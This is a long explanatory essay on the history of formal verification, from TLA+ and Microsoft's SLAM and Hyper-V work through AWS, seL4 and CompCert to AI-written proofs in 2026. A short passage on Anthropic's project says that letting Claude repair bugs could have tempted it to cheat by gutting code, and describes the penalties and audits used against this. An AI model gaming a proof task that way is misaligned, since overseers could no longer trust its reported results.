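The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\A` means "for all", `\E` means "there is" and `#` means "is not equal to". A prime marks a value after the step. `Take(p)` allows process p to start using the printer if p is waiting and no process is using the printer. The last line specifies that the system starts as `Init` describes, and that every step either follows `Next` or leaves `state` unchanged.

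Lamport believed that a practical model checker for a language as expressive as TLA+ was impossible, and he advised against writing one. Yuan Yu, a colleague at Digital, wrote one anyway, called TLC. It handles nearly all the specifications that engineers write, though only for limited sizes, such as three processors. Jackson and Wing were therefore right that engineers would want automatic analysis, but TLC provided it without requiring a smaller language.

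TLA+ has not solved the problem of composition. Batson and Lamport argue that nobody can understand a distributed system by studying its components separately. Their engineers wrote one specification of about 2,000 lines for a whole design, and they considered a design too complicated to understand if it needed many more lines than that.

Like the proofs behind an A1 security rating, a TLA+ check covers the design and not the code. Another limit, which Lamport notes in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, is that the language can express that every run ends correctly, but not that 99 per cent of runs do. It therefore could not directly express the probability bounds that Dalrymple and colleagues would accept from a verifier.

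### QuickCheck keeps the specification and drops the proof

In 2000 Koen Claessen and John Hughes, then at Chalmers University in Sweden, published QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property that should hold for all inputs, and the tool tries it on randomly generated ones, 100 by default. This is called property-based testing. A property for the midpoint in binary search might be:

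```
prop_mid low high =
  (0 <= low && low <= high) ==>
    (low <= mid low high && mid low high <= high)
```

The tool tests the same statement about the midpoint that someone would prove, but the result depends on how the tool chooses its inputs. If it tries only small positions, the faulty midpoint passes every test. If it draws them evenly from 0 to 2,147,483,647, about half the tests fail. Even 100 passes prove nothing about the inputs it did not try. However, the programmer gets an answer within seconds and never has to find an invariant.

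Programmers have since copied the idea in many other languages, a well-known example being Hypothesis for Python. Rushby's survey describes a related method in which a solver constructs the test inputs, much as in KLEE. In both methods, engineers decide which properties matter instead of inventing test cases.

### How much of the benefit comes from writing

Peter Neumann valued attempts at design proofs because they exposed flaws. Users of specification languages often go further and claim that most of the benefit comes from writing the specification, even if no tool ever checks it.

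Writing a specification might help by exposing ambiguities. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne gives the example requirement "all messages are logged". Formalising it means deciding whether "all" includes messages that never reach the system, whether the system may log a message twice, and what should happen if the server fails halfway through. Zave had the same experience with Chord, where one published invariant was so unclear that, depending on the reading, it was often false, trivially true or a repetition of another.

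The evidence that writing a specification provides most of the benefit is weaker. Lamport cites a project in which starting with a TLA+ model cut the code of a real-time operating system by a factor of ten. The engineers estimated a five- to tenfold reduction compared with an earlier version of their system. They might have written less code the second time even without the model.

At Intel, engineers spent about two months writing a TLA+ specification of a cache-coherence protocol. They returned to the whiteboard a few times because writing it exposed new cases in which the order of events mattered. They then spent about four weeks running TLC and fixing the bugs it found. Batson and Lamport say the main benefit came from TLC, but they give no count of the bugs found at each stage.

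A later Intel report, quoted in Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+*, credits formal work with finding "hundreds of bugs" before engineers described the circuits in detail. It also does not separate the bugs found by writing specifications from those found by checking them. In the areas the work covered, only one design bug reached the manufactured chip. The team had accepted a mistaken claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols.

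In 2000 Lamport, Tuttle and Yu, three researchers at Compaq, published a TLA+ specification with a deliberate bug as a public challenge. *The Wildfire Verification Challenge Problem* reports that Georges Gonthier, who later formalised the four-colour theorem, found the bug without any mechanical help. He also found a second, fairly simple error that the three researchers had not known about. Careful reading can therefore find errors in a specification, but the researchers had missed the second error while writing theirs, even though Lamport had designed TLA+.

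None of these cases compares a team that only wrote a specification with one that also checked it, so they are evidence that writing a specification exposes ambiguities and some design errors, but not that it accounts for most of the benefit. Tools also affect whether people write specifications at all. Rushby thought programmers had been reluctant to write them because they saw little reward for the effort, and an automatic check provides an immediate reward.

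### Stating what AI-written code should do

AI systems now write much of the code, and can write proofs about it too, but somebody still has to say what the code is for. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically choose the first without asking. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, wants AI to help turn such requests into specifications that a tool can check. If the user meant the second, they could take several forms:

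| Form | What it contains | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the code on that input |
| Run-time check | The result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input | Checks each result as the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition, for every possible input | Tries to prove it |
| Specialised language | A complete description of the task | Generates the code from it |

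It is hard to know whether the specification is right, because only the user can say what the user meant. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic method found the gap by altering the correct outputs of known tests and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The method doesn't need a finished program, but somebody has to supply correct tests.

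Another tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped develop the tool. Because TiCoder asks only about differing results, it also misses any error that all the candidates share.

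Lahiri concedes that most of the results concern self-contained functions, and asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. Better models may write better specifications, but they cannot remove the need to ask the user about anything the request left open. Wayne points out that some requirements don't depend on asking the user, since nobody wants a program that crashes or has security holes. Most of these are partial guarantees that type checkers and static analysers already target. A requirement to tell parks from birds is much harder to specify, because people can give examples of each but cannot easily define the difference mathematically.

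*Agents as Software* (2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, which interpret ambiguous requests and take actions with real effects. It proposes starting with specifications of what an agent should do, some with conditions written in ordinary language, and analysing the agent's prompts, plans and tools before deployment. The stated goal is to make the agent's behaviour easier to inspect and govern, while accepting that it will remain probabilistic.

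## Formal methods at Microsoft and Amazon Web Services

In the early 2000s Microsoft began automatically checking a few important properties of Windows drivers, much as Jackson and Wing had recommended. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began checking the designs of its services in 2011. Both companies also attempted fuller proofs, with mixed results.

### How SLAM checks a driver

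A device driver is a program that lets an operating system use a piece of hardware. Hardware makers write many of the drivers for Windows, and a faulty one can crash the whole machine. Each driver must follow rules about how it calls Windows. For example, it must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold.

Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, date the start of Microsoft's SLAM project to early 2000. SLAM checks such rules by model checking, but a driver has far too many states to search directly. Consider this fragment:

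```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

SLAM proves that it obeys the lock rule in two rounds:

1. **Abstract.** SLAM builds a simpler program with the same branches, loops and calls but only true/false variables. At first the only variable is "the lock is held". Nothing records x, so each test may go either way.
2. **Model check.** SLAM searches every path through the simpler program. It finds one that skips `acquire` and then calls `release`, which breaks the rule.
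3. **Test the path.** SLAM follows the same path through the real code by symbolic execution. The path requires x > 0 to be false at the first test and true at the second. No value of x allows that, so the error isn't real.
4. **Refine.** SLAM adds "x > 0" as a second true/false variable and starts again. The two tests now always agree, and the search finds no way to break the rule.

The simpler program can do everything the driver can, and usually more, so if it never breaks the rule, neither does the driver. If the path in step 3 had been possible, SLAM would have reported it to the programmer as a bug.

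Refinement can in principle go on for ever, but SLAM reached a definite answer more than 96 per cent of the time on large classes of drivers, according to the team's retrospective, *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011).

### The rise and retirement of the Static Driver Verifier

Microsoft formed a Windows team in 2002 to turn SLAM into a product, the Static Driver Verifier (SDV). The team had to write the rules and a simplified model of the parts of Windows that call a driver or that a driver calls. SDV's proofs depend on that model. With the rules and model written, a driver's developer had to supply only its build script.

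Writing rules for SDV was hard at first, and a senior manager said "it takes a Ph.D." In 2007 the team wrote guidelines and handed the work to two engineers with no background in verification, and later to summer interns. The version released with Windows 7 in 2009 had more than 210 rules, of which experts in formal verification had written only 60. One group of Windows designers changed a new driver interface when they could not express a rule about it naturally.

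During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools, and SDV still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Between 90 and 98 per cent of its reports were correct, depending on the type of driver. In another run, SDV checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours on one eight-core machine.

These are the developers' own figures, but the bugs are convincing evidence because other tools had missed them and Microsoft fixed them all. The retrospective has no reliable data on drivers from other companies. The developers also acknowledge there that SLAM could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, code that runs several tasks at once, or properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory.

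Microsoft has since dropped the tool. The *SDV Deprecation Announcement* told developers that the driver kit for Windows 24H2 would not include SDV and that CodeQL would replace it. CodeQL lets engineers query code as a database for suspicious patterns. It works on more kinds of driver project, and a separate team at GitHub maintains it. But a query that finds nothing does not prove that a driver obeys a rule, and CodeQL could not read SDV's existing rules.

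Most developers who replied to Microsoft did not mind losing SDV. One wrote that the company had let its tools "atrophy to the point where they're barely usable". SDV was still useful in principle, but it needed continual upkeep, and Microsoft preferred to spend that effort on a more general tool.

### The attempt to verify Hyper-V

Hyper-V is Microsoft's hypervisor, a layer of software that lets one computer act as several, as Digital's VAX kernel did. From 2007 to 2010, Microsoft and German researchers tried to prove its code correct. Unlike the builders of most earlier verified kernels, they started with a commercial product that its programmers had not designed for proof. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly language (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, *VCC*, 2009).

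VCC, the verifier they built, reads preconditions, postconditions and invariants that engineers add to the C code. It checks one function at a time, relying only on the stated conditions of the functions it calls, and passes the resulting formulas to Z3. The engineers can also add "ghost" variables, which record facts for the proof and do not appear in the compiled program. The project's stated aim was the sound verification of deep properties, "not bug-finding".

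By June 2009, fourteen engineers had written about 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions, or 20 per cent of the code. At their rate of about two functions a day, the remaining functions would have taken about 700 more working days if they were similar to those already verified. VCC needed 25 seconds for an average function, but one successful proof had originally taken some 14 hours. The engineers spent most of their time working out whether a proof had failed because of an error in the code, an error in the annotations, or a solver timeout.

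The project ended with important and difficult parts of Hyper-V verified, but not the whole. Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz write in *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* that in 2010 they were far from an overall theory of correctness "even on paper". C programs assume that memory keeps whatever they store in it and that each function call has somewhere to put its data. Hyper-V's own C code had to set up both, so a proof that took them for granted risked being circular. The processor manuals also left out details that the proof needed, which in Hoare's terms meant that nobody had yet written down all the axioms for the machine.

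Microsoft later returned to Hyper-V with a much smaller goal. An attacker who controls a virtual machine can send malformed messages to the hypervisor, and the code that reads them is an obvious place for a memory error. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi, 2022) describes EverParse3D, a tool that generates C code with a proof from a description of a message format. Engineers described nearly 100 kinds of message, and the generated code replaced handwritten code in Hyper-V's networking. About 6,000 lines of description produced 30,000 lines of C, and the proofs took 82 seconds to check. EverParse3D generates code in a form that it can prove, whereas VCC's engineers had to annotate existing code.

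### Dafny and Project Everest

Rustan Leino, who had worked on Nelson's extended static checkers, created the programming language Dafny at Microsoft Research. In Dafny, the specification is part of the program. This is Hoare's division example:

```
method Divide(x: nat, y: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires y > 0
  ensures x == r + y * q && r < y
{
  q, r := 0, x;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q
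  {
    r := r - y;
    q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

The programmer supplies the precondition (`requires`), the postcondition (`ensures`) and the loop invariant. Dafny turns them into formulas, and Z3 does the proof that Hoare wrote by hand. Unlike Hoare's method, Dafny also requires a proof that the loop ends, so it rejects the program if the programmer deletes `requires y > 0`.

Project Everest was Microsoft's most ambitious attempt at full proof after Hyper-V. Jeannette Wing prompted the project, which began in 2016, according to the Project Everest Team (2025), in *Project Everest*. Twenty years earlier, she and Jackson had argued for aiming lower. Microsoft, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University set out to produce verified replacements for the software behind HTTPS, which secures connections to websites. At one stage, dozens of people worked on about 600,000 lines of code and proofs, which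 they rebuilt hundreds of times a day, according to Microsoft's *Project Everest*.

Users adopted parts of Everest separately. Mozilla adopted verified code from Everest's cryptographic library, HACL\*, for Firefox 57 in 2017, and the blockchain Tezos also uses the library. *Verification of a Merkle Patricia Tree Library Using F\** (2021) lists what HACL\*'s proofs cover: memory safety, full functional correctness of each cryptographic routine, and freedom from several attacks that infer secrets from information such as how long a calculation takes. EverParse3D also came out of Everest. Cryptographic routines suit proof for much the same reasons as chip arithmetic. They are short, mathematicians have already defined what they should compute, and an error can do serious harm.

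### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon turned to formal methods for practical reasons. Chris Newcombe, an engineer at AWS, was unhappy that well-tested services still had serious bugs. After reading Zave's work on Chord, Newcombe tried Alloy, found it too limited for the data structures AWS used, and then came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper by Lamport.

The first big success was with DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer, Tim Rath, had simulated lost and reordered messages, run long stress tests and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, the TLC model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest version had 35 steps. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that extensive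 design reviews, code reviews and tests had missed the bug.

The 2014 version of that paper, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues' *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, lists six specifications:

| Service and part | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage): network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3: moving data between machines | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
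| DynamoDB: replication and membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks): volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | None found; missed a liveness bug |
| Lock manager: replication | 318 | 1 bug |

The engineers missed the liveness bug because they had checked only safety properties.

Rare bugs matter more at Amazon than at most companies. S3 was already handling 1.1 million requests a second in 2013. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request happens about every 15 minutes.

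Newcombe and colleagues were sure that other methods would not have found some of these bugs. Nobody can test that directly, but two engineers who wrote very different specifications of the same algorithm found the same bug, so the benefit did not depend entirely on one person's way of modelling.

By the time of the 2015 paper, engineers had used TLA+ on ten systems in seven teams. Beginners, some of whom worked only in evenings and at weekends, got useful results in two to three weeks. Newcombe advertised the method as "debugging designs" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because engineers associated them with impractical research.

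The early users may have been unusually keen. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that when AWS tried to spread TLA+ beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn it. Brooker had also co-written the earlier, more optimistic account. AWS still used TLA+, and Amazon Web Services (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code. But the company also adopted P, a language in which engineers describe a system as machines that move between states and send each other messages, which is closer to how they already think about their services.

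### From checking designs to checking running systems

Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how anyone knew that the code matched the verified design, and in 2015 Amazon acknowledged that nobody did. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks logs from a system in testing or in use against its P specification. This is weaker than a proof because it covers only events that occur, but it lets engineers use the same specification before and after release.

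Engineers have also written specifications to improve performance. Some modelled the Aurora database in P and TLA+ and found a way to cut a common operation from two network round trips to one and a half without losing safety. Others sped up RSA encryption on an Amazon processor by up to 94 per cent, and proved the faster code correct in HOL Light, a relative of HOL. Managers can measure these gains, but they cannot see the outages that a proof prevents.

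These methods are poorly suited to some failures. If a service slows briefly, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests. The extra load slows it further, and it may stay overloaded long after the original problem has passed. Every component follows its specification, but customers cannot use the service. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict this. Brooker and Desai say AWS now uses simulation to study it, but describe the tools as still at an early stage.

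### Proofs about who may do what

Cloud customers write access policies that state who may read or change their data. A small mistake in a policy can expose private files to the whole internet. Amazon's tool Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula about an unknown request and passes it to an SMT solver. Suppose a customer edits a policy and wants to know whether the new version lets anyone in whom the old one kept out. Zelkova can look for a request r that satisfies

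```
New(r) and not Old(r)
```

The solver looks for a request that only the new policy allows. If no possible request fits that description, the new policy grants nothing extra. Customers do not need to know that a solver is involved. In 2022 Neha Rungta of Amazon published a paper on this work titled *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*.

Access policies suit solvers because they have no loops and the questions people ask about them are short. AWS designed Cedar, a policy language it introduced in 2023, for such analysis. According to Brooker and Desai, engineers wrote a version of Cedar in Dafny, proved security properties of it, and ran a huge number of tests comparing it with the faster Rust version that customers use. The proof therefore covers the Dafny version, and only tests connect it to the Rust one. AWS published both versions, so outsiders can check the work.

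Amazon went further with its authorisation engine, which decides whether to allow each request to AWS. Aleks Chakarov and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that they had spent four years writing a new engine in Dafny and translating it automatically into Java. Services call the engine about a billion times a second. Since nobody had a complete specification of the old engine, the team compared the two on about 10^15 real requests before switching in 2024. The new engine was three times as fast as the old one.

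Firecracker, which isolates AWS customers from each other, has a narrower proof. Its engineers used a tool called Kani to prove key properties of the code that handles messages from customers' virtual machines. Microsoft did similar work for Hyper-V's networking.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

Amazon has also turned this technology into a product for AI. Its automated reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, compare a language model's answers with a customer's written rules. A language model first translates the customer's document into logical rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, the system translates its answer into logic, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.

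Suppose a company's employees qualify for parental leave only after twelve months, and a chatbot tells someone with eight months' service that they qualify. The solver finds a contradiction if the system has translated the rule correctly. But if the system has translated "only after twelve months" as "anyone with twelve months qualifies", the translated rule doesn't cover people with eight months, so the solver finds no contradiction.

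Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which is the company's own best-case figure. The solver is the most trustworthy part, but the result also depends on two translations from ordinary language. Errors elsewhere, such as GPT-4's faulty list specification and the mismatched Lean files in OpenAI's mathematics release, give reason for caution about these translations. Neither case involved Amazon's product, which at least asks the customer to review the rules. Even a perfect check establishes only that an answer agrees with the document, which may be wrong or out of date.

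### Why it worked there, and where else it might

Honeywell and Digital had to persuade customers to pay extra for a proof. AWS writes and runs its own services, so it bears much of the cost when they fail and can justify verification by the failures that verification prevents. Microsoft did not own most drivers, but bugs in them crashed its operating system, and it could require evidence from static analysis before certifying them.

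Most of the successes also involved narrow properties, such as using a lock correctly or reading a message safely. Microsoft owned Hyper-V's code and had expert researchers on the project, but it did not finish verifying the whole program. Fuller proofs can succeed, as Amazon's did for its authorisation engine, though its engineers rewrote the program for the purpose.

Automation meant that each further check took little work. Once experts had written SDV's rules, a machine could apply them to thousands of drivers, and Everest's builds rechecked its proofs as the code changed.

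Both companies also employed the people who invented the tools. SLAM's researchers helped the Windows team turn it into a product. Leino later moved to Amazon, as did Ankush Desai, who had developed P with colleagues at Microsoft. The two companies are therefore not independent evidence that any large firm could do the same. Most of the accounts come from employees, who have more reason to publish successes than abandoned projects.

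*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) finds that industrial use of verification remains limited, despite successes such as the authorisation engine. Brooker and Desai blame steep learning curves, tools that still feel academic, and universities that rarely teach basic formal reasoning. A smaller company must also spread the cost of a specification over far fewer users. Brooker and Desai expected AI assistants to make specifications easier to write, which would help such companies most, since they cannot hire an expert like Leino.

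## Full proofs of working software, from seL4 to AI-written proofs

Amazon's authorisation engine was a late addition to the few working programs that engineers have proved correct more or less in full. The first were a compiler and an operating-system kernel, in the 2000s, about forty years after Floyd's paper. Most of these proofs took experts years. In 2026 AI systems began producing proofs about existing programs in weeks. These proofs cover far more code than the older ones, but most of them prove much less about it.

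### The chain of proofs behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves file systems, device drivers and as much else as possible to ordinary programs. It mainly divides up memory and processor time and passes messages. In 2009 a group at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a proof of its C code, a step that the UCLA and KSOS projects never completed. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) describe the work in *seL4*. They used Isabelle/HOL to relate three descriptions of the kernel:

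1. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to run any program that is ready.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. Here the scheduler follows a definite rule based on priorities.
3. The C code is what engineers compile.

Each description refines the one above it, which means that it can do only what the one above allows:

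```
behaviours(C code)  ⊆  behaviours(executable specification)
                    ⊆  behaviours(abstract specification)
```

For example, a scheduler that always picks the highest-priority program refines one that may pick any. Anything true of every behaviour the abstract specification allows is also true of the C code, so the group could prove many properties of the code by proving them about the short specification. In 2013 researchers added a check that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler on the processors the check covers.

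Refinement does not preserve secrecy as easily. Suppose a specification lets the kernel display either 0 or 1. The specification reveals no secrets, but a program that always displays one bit of a secret key still refines it. To prove that seL4 enforces confidentiality, a property close to Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, the researchers first had to remove such free choices from the specification, including the choice of what runs next. Anyone relying on this guarantee had to set the schedule for the different groups of programs when compiling the kernel and could not change it while the system ran.

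Proofcraft (2026), a company led by members of the original team, reports that it relaxed this restriction in June 2026. A system can now load a new timetable as it runs, for example to give programs longer turns while they start up. That month the company also completed the first proof of functional correctness for a version of seL4 that lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor, as they do in cars, though so far only for RISC-V processors. In August it finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Seventeen years after the first proof, major new features and new kinds of processor still require more proof, and the company is working on machines with several processor cores.

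seL4 took about two person-years to build and about twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, spent nearly half of the effort on reusable tools and methods, and estimated that a second kernel would take about six person-years to verify. They also found 144 bugs in the C code through the proof, after testing and use had exposed 16.

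To prove the theorem in 2009, the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly language and the code that starts the kernel all worked correctly. They also assumed that no device could write to memory without the kernel's control. The later check of the machine code removed only the assumption about the compiler.

### CompCert, HACMS and verified cryptography

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA wrote the C compiler CompCert and proved it correct in Rocq. zoep counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. The theorem says that if CompCert compiles a program that never does anything the C language leaves undefined, the machine code behaves in a way the original program allowed. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

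In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested this guarantee with a tool that generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some program. They found six such errors in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not then cover. In two other cases, CompCert put a number too large for 16 bits into a 16-bit field of a PowerPC instruction, because its formal description of the processor omitted that limit. But about six processor-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, while all the other compilers had such errors in theirs.

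This is strong evidence that a full proof can provide the guarantee it is meant to, since the testers did not build CompCert and their tool had found errors in every competing compiler. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover or in its model of the machine. After their reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

In 2012 DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ARIA later took as a model. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe it in *The HACMS program*. At the start, a red team of hired attackers easily took over a commercial quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with verified components and languages that rule out common errors. They also put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The red team started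 with control of Little Bird's camera software, and after six weeks it could crash that software but could not reach the rest of the helicopter.

A failed attack is weak evidence by itself, as the Air Force had recognised in 1972, but this test is more informative because an earlier break-in had succeeded and the attackers had a head start. It also shows how proving a small part of a large system can protect the rest. Most of the helicopter's software had no full proof, but the kernel stopped a break-in in one part from spreading.

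Verified cryptography reached the most people. Many web users were running fully verified code years before AI wrote such proofs. Firefox included the HACL\* code, and Chrome's developers adopted arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography, an MIT project that generates code with a Rocq proof. One widely used encryption scheme calculates with remainders modulo 2^255 − 19. A program on a 64-bit processor can store each of these numbers in five pieces of 51 bits. The 13 spare bits in each word let the program add several pieces before carrying, which saves time but requires a check that no sum overflows its word. Fiat Cryptography works out the range of every piece, much as an interval analyser would, and proves that it fits.

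### Turning tests into theorems

Each of these successes took experts a long time, so proof did not become routine. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a model generates.

Anthropic and the start-up Theorem tested this idea on a large scale the following October, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Their team included Dino Distefano, who helped create Infer, and Jason Gross, who had worked on Fiat Cryptography. Instead of asking developers for specifications, they used fuzz harnesses, the short programs that many open-source projects already keep for passing a fuzzer's random data to their libraries. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

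1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one RISC-V program, with added checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory or performs an undefined operation.
2. A tool combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool then generates a new theorem about the repaired program, and Claude tries to prove that.

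The theorem is that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places data in memory. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and stops with an error unless the result matches the original, the theorem also implies that the result matches for every such input.

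Letting Claude repair bugs could have encouraged it to cheat, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalised changes to the library, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited all the changes.

Claude completed proofs for 239 test entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. These bugs are better evidence of practical value than the line count, because the projects were already using the same test entry points to look for bugs.

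The guarantee covers only programs that run one task at a time and contain all their libraries, on a processor that behaves as described. Most people run these libraries on other processors and load them separately from the program. Proving that a program won't crash also doesn't rule out most mistakes in what it computes.

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object that a harness usually calls a library in only one way. In their invented example, a library reads data from a stream but limits each request to the length of the whole stream instead of the length of what is left. The harness reads once, so its proof succeeds. But a program that requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end.

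They then examined 29 of the libraries. On average, the harnesses used only 22 per cent of the functions the libraries offer. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5 per cent. Even these figures overstate how thoroughly the libraries are tested, because a harness can call every function and still miss errors that depend on the order of the calls.

Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write broader harnesses, which turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls and reach 89 per cent of the functions on average. Fuzzing with these harnesses exposed new bugs. The team left the proofs as a challenge to others. These proofs will be harder because a library can change its stored data at every call, so the prover needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls.

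The Anthropic project also included some fuller proofs. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to its published standard. Claude also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The team compared this interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time, and the remaining cases were known exceptions. The comparison is necessary because the proof cannot show that the description of Python is right.

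### An operating system in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system. This proof is the closest AI-assisted counterpart to seL4's. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly language, and its programmers did not design it to be verified. It runs on several cores and includes a file system, which seL4 leaves to other programs.

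Their proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler. It implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that files stay consistent even if the power fails partway through a change. The main theorem describes what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system may produce is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages.

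Like Hoare's original theorem, this one does not guarantee that the system ever produces a result. A system that printed nothing would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running xv6 to check that it responds. Unlike the seL4 team, they also did not prove that one program cannot learn another's secrets.

The project took 102 days, including the time to build its framework. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V organisation's formal description of its processors. A proof based on that description would have inherited the error. The researchers had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper.

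### Signal and ordinary processors

Google DeepMind used an AI system, AlphaProof Code, to verify part of Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the system's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines for the whole study. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

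Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and only about 1 per cent of the code needed their review. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and each time AlphaProof Code proved the altered version insecure. This is a useful test of the specification, because a specification that was too weak would have let the faulty versions pass. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

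The security firm Zellic has begun verifying programs for x86, the processor family found in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the firm believes is the first published proof of a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. glibc does a lot of work before a program's own code begins. To compare two pieces of text, it selects a routine of 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while the routine in the simpler library that Anthropic used has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

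Zellic's theorem guarantees how every run ends once it reaches the program's own code, but a run may still crash during glibc's start-up. The theorem also assumes the exact processor model in Zellic's test machine and that the operating system grants every request for memory. Zellic started the work only in mid-September 2026 and calls the release a research preview. The release is evidence that such proofs are possible on x86, but not yet that they take few resources to produce.

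### Longer proofs, less labour

AI-written proofs are much longer than human ones. The human-written proof of seL4 has about 23 lines per line of source code, while the AI-written proof of xv6 has about 240. Part of the difference is that the original seL4 proof stopped at the C code, while the xv6 proof goes down to the machine. Per machine instruction, the xv6 proof has about 180 lines. The proof of a typical harness in the Anthropic project has about 33, or 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions. The harness probably needs fewer because it runs one task at a time and less is proved about it.

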